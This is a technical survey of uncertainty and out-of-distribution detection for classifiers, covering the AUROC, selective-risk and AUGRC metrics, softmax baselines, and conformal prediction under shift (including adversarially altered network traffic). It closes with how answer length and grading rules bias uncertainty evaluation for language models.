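| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
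| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

The softmax baseline had the best near-OOD result of the three in the standard test and the worst in the full-spectrum test. MOS, which sorts images into broad groups of classes before choosing a class, fell the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

The baseline does much worse on the added images than these averages suggest. AUROC on a combined ID set is the average of the AUROCs on its parts, weighted by the number of images. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images and the other two additions have 10,000 each, against 45,000 ordinary test images. For the baseline to fall from 76.0% to 60.8%, its AUROC on the added images alone must be about 47%. This means that, slightly more often than not, the baseline rated a shifted picture of a known class as more likely to be OOD than a picture of a new class.

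A detector that refuses shifted images of known classes fails to tell new classes from new conditions, but its refusals may still be useful. The classifier's accuracy was 76% on ordinary test images and fell to 54% when Zhang and colleagues added shifted ones. Many of the refusals that lower the full-spectrum AUROC would therefore have prevented an error. The drop in AUROC matters to an operator who wants to collect examples of new classes, but avoiding mistakes is a different goal and needs a different measure.

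In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tested whether detectors respond more to new classes or to changes in style. Their dataset comes from the same larger collection as ImageNet-1K, so its images show new classes in a familiar style. They compared it with ImageNet-R, which changes the style instead, and matched groups of images by their distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image. At equal distance, newer detectors responded more strongly to the change in style than to the new classes. In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's label unchanged but lowered the image's rank by nearly 40% under two detectors, ViM and ReAct.

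They also found that the newer detectors' gains on earlier benchmarks came from accepting more of the ID images that the classifier mislabels. An OOD benchmark counts each of those acceptances as correct.

Better training can improve both detection of shifted data and generalisation to it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects that researchers have turned to detection instead of generalisation. In the full-spectrum test, training with AugMix raised accuracy from 54.4% to 57.5%. It also raised near-OOD AUROC from 60.8% to 63.1% for the baseline and from 61.2% to 69.7% for SHE, the best near-OOD result in that test. It did not help SHE on far-OOD images.

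### Selective risk

A measure of reliable decisions has to count wrong labels among the inputs the system accepts. Let $e(x) = 1$ if the classifier's label is wrong, which it always is for an image of a new class. At a threshold $\lambda$, the coverage of the whole stream of inputs and the selective risk are

$$C(\lambda) = P(S(x) < \lambda), \qquad R(\lambda) = P\big(e(x) = 1 \mid S(x) < \lambda\big)$$

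The risk-coverage curve plots $R$ against $C$ as the threshold varies. With a good score, the curve stays low until the system has accepted nearly all the inputs it can label correctly.

Suppose a test contains eight ID images, six of which a classifier labels correctly, and two images of new classes. In the table, C is a correctly labeled ID image, W is a wrongly labeled ID image and N is an image of a new class. Each detector ranks the ten images from least to most suspect.

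| Detector | Ranking | AUROC for new classes | Errors among the first six | Average selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C C W C C W C C N N | 100% | 2 of 6 | 24% |
| B | C C C C C N C W N W | 75% | 1 of 6 | 13% |

Detector A separates new classes from old ones perfectly, but it rates the classifier's mistakes as no more uncertain than many of its correct answers. Detector B accepts one unfamiliar image early but leaves fewer errors among the accepted images, so an operator who accepts six images should choose B.

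The last column averages the selective risk over all ten possible cut-offs, which is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this average gives too much weight to errors near the top of the list. If the least suspect image is misclassified, the curve starts at a risk of 100%. On CIFAR-10, one score had a better AURC than another that had higher accuracy and ranked errors better. The cause was a few confident errors, out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

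They propose averaging the share of all inputs, refused ones included, that the system accepts and mislabels. When all the inputs come from known classes, this average has a simple form. With $a$ for the classifier's accuracy and $A_f$ for the probability that a random wrong answer looks more suspect than a random right one,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - A_f)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

A classifier with 90% accuracy and an $A_f$ of 90% has an AUGRC of 1.4%. One with 95% accuracy and an $A_f$ of 85% has an AUGRC of 0.8%, so it lets through fewer errors on average even though its score is worse at detecting them. This matters for methods such as EDL, which change both the classifier and the score. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores by each of the two areas, the top three differed on five of six datasets.

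### Softmax across several sources of failure

Early tests of uncertainty under shift measured calibration, the agreement between a classifier's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) corrupted test images with increasing severity and found that calibration worsened along with accuracy. Good calibration on clean images did not ensure good calibration on corrupted ones, and ensembles performed best under corruption. But as Hendrycks and Gimpel found earlier, badly calibrated probabilities can still rank inputs well.

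*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had tested confidence scores almost entirely on unshifted data, with the 2019 study one of the few exceptions. Researchers had tested OOD detectors only on new classes. Jaeger and colleagues ran the same tests on about a dozen scores from these separate fields, using six ID datasets. The tests covered ordinary test images, corrupted images, unseen varieties of known classes and entirely new classes.

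No score beat the softmax baseline across the whole range. Maximum softmax probability, either from one pass or averaged over dropout passes, was the best or close to the best on everything except new classes. Scores designed for OOD detection led on far-OOD images but lost most of that lead on near-OOD images, and softmax was well ahead on corrupted images and unseen varieties.

They also found no sign that measures of epistemic uncertainty have a special advantage under shift. When a convolutional network was tested on camera-trap photographs of species left out of training, mutual information had an average selective risk of 21.8%, worse than the 17.5% for expected entropy, even though mutual information should do better on new classes, where the model lacks knowledge.

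Some published gains over softmax may come from rounding errors in the softmax baseline. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, standard 32-bit arithmetic produced rounding errors for 82% of images, because softmax rounded very high probabilities to exactly 1, so they could no longer be ranked. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting the classifier's mistakes from 85.9% to 94.9%. A new score that avoids softmax could therefore beat the 32-bit baseline by nine points without being more informative.

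Later work mostly agrees with Jaeger and colleagues. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky cite four studies, including Jaeger and colleagues', that found no improvement over softmax for detecting errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier followed the same protocol, and their results also favoured softmax-based scores for errors on ID images. Their shift tests compared OOD images only with correctly labelled ID images, so those tests do not penalise a score for missing errors on ID images.

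Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report a clearer improvement. They argue that most feature-based scores add little because softmax already contains the same information about class separation. Their method, CANARY, adds a measure of how typical an image is of its predicted class, using the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main pattern of the training data. With every setting chosen on ID data alone, it matched or improved on softmax in 382 of 385 shift tests across five networks, with the largest gains on naturally shifted photographs. This count does not measure how many errors the method prevents, but it is good evidence that adding CANARY rarely does harm.

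### Camera traps, hospitals and satellites

Two of Jaeger and colleagues' datasets come from fieldwork, one with wildlife photographs from automatic cameras and the other with images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. The next table gives the average selective risk of softmax and Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer. Mahalanobis distance on such a network had recently achieved the best results on standard OOD benchmarks.

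| Test | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, ordinary test images | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| Wildlife, shifted images of known species | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Wildlife, new species | 26.7% | 36.0% |
| Tissue, shifted images | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-10, new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 20.8% | 18.5% |

Mahalanobis distance wins on both pairs of benchmark datasets but loses on every field test, including the one with new species. That loss is the most informative, because the method is known mainly for detecting new classes. The rows are not comparable with each other, since the risk also depends on how many images of new classes each test contains.

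Low risk on images from familiar hospitals did not ensure low risk on shifted images. A vision transformer trained with dropout, with predictions averaged over 50 passes, had a slightly lower risk than the plain network on ordinary tissue images. On the shifted images its risk was 30.4%, nearly five times the plain network's 6.3%. With a convolutional network, using dropout in the same way made little difference (15.1% and 14.3%). Results on this dataset varied a lot between training runs, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general finding.

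Softmax confidence can also fail in real use. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, measured how much accuracy improved when a system rejected the 10% of images on which it was least confident. The improvement shrank to zero as the shift became more severe, and for the most overconfident models, rejecting those images lowered accuracy. On average, about a tenth of the test images led to confident errors associated with a large shift. No confidence threshold can remove such errors without removing many correct answers.

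*CURE-OOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict patients' survival from medical images. Ordinary OOD scores treat large logits as a sign of confidence, but in these models a large logit means a high risk of the event in a given period. When images were acquired differently, the models tended to predict higher risk for them, so the scores could rank these unfamiliar images as more familiar than the in-distribution ones.

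Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite two medical benchmarks that appear to disagree. In one, no score beat softmax across all sources of failure. In the other, *OpenMIBOOD*, feature-based scores did best. Both results may be right, because the first benchmark is about the classifier's errors and the second is about separating sources of images.

### A second score and its threshold

One approach, used by DS-F1, is to score unfamiliarity and likely error separately. Li and colleagues combined maximum softmax probability with each of many OOD scores. On CIFAR-100, the best pairing lowered average selective risk from 20.2% to 19.6% when the test included near-OOD images, and from 36.8% to 31.3% when it included far-OOD images.

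The calculation uses the test labels to choose the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage. Adding a score can't raise the risk under that rule, because the score's threshold can always be set to reject nothing. The near-OOD gain of 0.6 points is therefore very weak evidence that an operator would benefit.

On near-OOD images, training the classifier better helped more than adding a second score. The SURE+ training recipe combines altered training images, a search for weights that still work well after small changes, and averaging of the weights over the course of training. It raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With softmax as the only score, it lowered the risk to 17.3% on the near-OOD test and 31.4% on the far-OOD test. On far-OOD images, adding a second score helped about as much as the recipe, and combining the two lowered the risk to 25.3%.

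Thresholds also have to work on data not used to set them. Li and colleagues chose thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then tested the system with handwritten digits. The two scores together reached a DS-F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.4% for softmax alone. They would have reached 31.9% with thresholds chosen on the digits themselves. Choosing thresholds on a different OOD dataset therefore lowered DS-F1 by 5.9 points, almost four times the 1.6 points gained by adding the second score.

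### Guarantees and the data behind them

Some methods offer a guarantee instead of a benchmark average. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes Geifman and El-Yaniv's proposal to choose a threshold with a proven limit on selective risk, calculated from a binomial confidence interval. If a system accepts 500 labelled calibration images at a threshold fixed in advance and mislabels ten, its measured risk is 2%. The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 3.4%, so the operator can promise, with 95% confidence, that the risk on new images from the same source is no higher than that.

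Conformal prediction makes a different promise. The system returns a set of labels, and the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, describes the usual procedure. For each of $n$ labelled calibration examples, one computes a score that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability:

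$$s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

For an allowed failure rate $\alpha$, the cutoff $\hat q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score. For a new input $x$, the set contains every label $y$ with $1 - p_y(x) \leq \hat q$.

With 99 calibration images and $\alpha = 10\%$, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every class to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. An image with probabilities of 67% for cat, 24% for dog and 9% for horse gets the set {cat}, and one with 48%, 45% and 7% gets {cat, dog}. The size of the set shows how uncertain the model is. With a stricter cutoff the set can be empty, and Li treats an empty set as a refusal and sends the input to a person.

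The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration examples and the new one would not change the probability of the data. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the combined scores. It falls among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time for any model, however poor its probabilities. The guarantee holds only on average over inputs, so the sets can contain the correct label for 99% of cats and only 70% of horses.

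This argument fails when the data shift. If fog pushed the correct class's probability below 30% in a quarter of images, the sets would contain the correct label only 75% of the time, and the cutoff would not indicate the drop. For an image of a new class, no set of known labels can contain the correct one.

Li studies the problem with language models that classify network traffic as normal or as one of several kinds of attack. An attacker controls some of the features the models read, such as packet counts and durations, and can change them to lower the probability the models give the correct label. If the defender knows how the attacker alters traffic and can imitate it, recalibrating on the altered traffic restores the promised share of prediction sets that contain the correct label. Li also proves that this share falls below the promised level by at most the total variation distance between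 the calibration and test scores, a measure of how far two distributions differ. An operator cannot use this bound to work out how large the shortfall will be, because the scores of future traffic depend on labels nobody has yet.

Even after recalibration, the share of sets containing the correct label fell by up to 19 points when an attacker could query the model's score for that label while searching for changes. Li's remedy hides from the model every feature the attacker can change and every feature computed from those. In 180 attempts on three language models, the attack never altered the model's input. The remedy lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic by 7 to 14 points. It also works only where a defender can list what an attacker controls, and no such list exists for the pixels of a photograph.

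### Language models

Researchers test uncertainty scores for language models in two main ways. Some follow the image protocol and test on unfamiliar text, as McNamara did with multiple-choice questions from two collections. Because a large model may answer questions from a new collection well, many researchers instead test whether the score is higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

The second kind of test needs a grading rule. The rule is trivial for multiple choice, but a correct free-form answer can be worded in many ways. A common automatic rule measures the word overlap between the answer and a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" gets full marks. In the answer "The capital of France is the city of Paris", only one of the nine words matches, so precision is 1/9, recall is 1, and the F1 score is 0.2. A rule with a cutoff of 0.3 would mark this answer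 wrong.

Many uncertainty scores also depend on length. A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word). If every token has a probability of 90%, a three-token answer has a probability of 73% and a 20-token answer 12%. Long answers therefore look uncertain, and because the grading rule also tends to mark them wrong, the score appears to detect errors.

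Grading errors that depend on answer length can greatly inflate AUROC. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and 40 of each are right. Length doesn't predict correctness here, so a score that flags long answers as likely errors has a true AUROC of 50%. If the grading rule marks 20 of the correct long answers wrong, the measured AUROC rises to 71%.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Golinski and colleagues, 2025) proved that a bias shared by the uncertainty score and the grading rule distorts AUROC rankings. It compared seven grading rules and found that grading by another language model was among the least affected by answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) found that grading with a language model instead of word overlap lowered the measured performance of several published detectors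 by up to 45.9%. Simple scores based on answer length rivalled much more elaborate methods.

Answer length matters even when the possible answers are fixed. Li's traffic classifiers choose among written labels, and a label with more tokens tends to get a lower total probability, even after the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Li therefore uses the same label wording in calibration and testing. This preserves the conformal guarantee, but the size of the prediction sets and the results for each class still depend on how the labels split into tokens.
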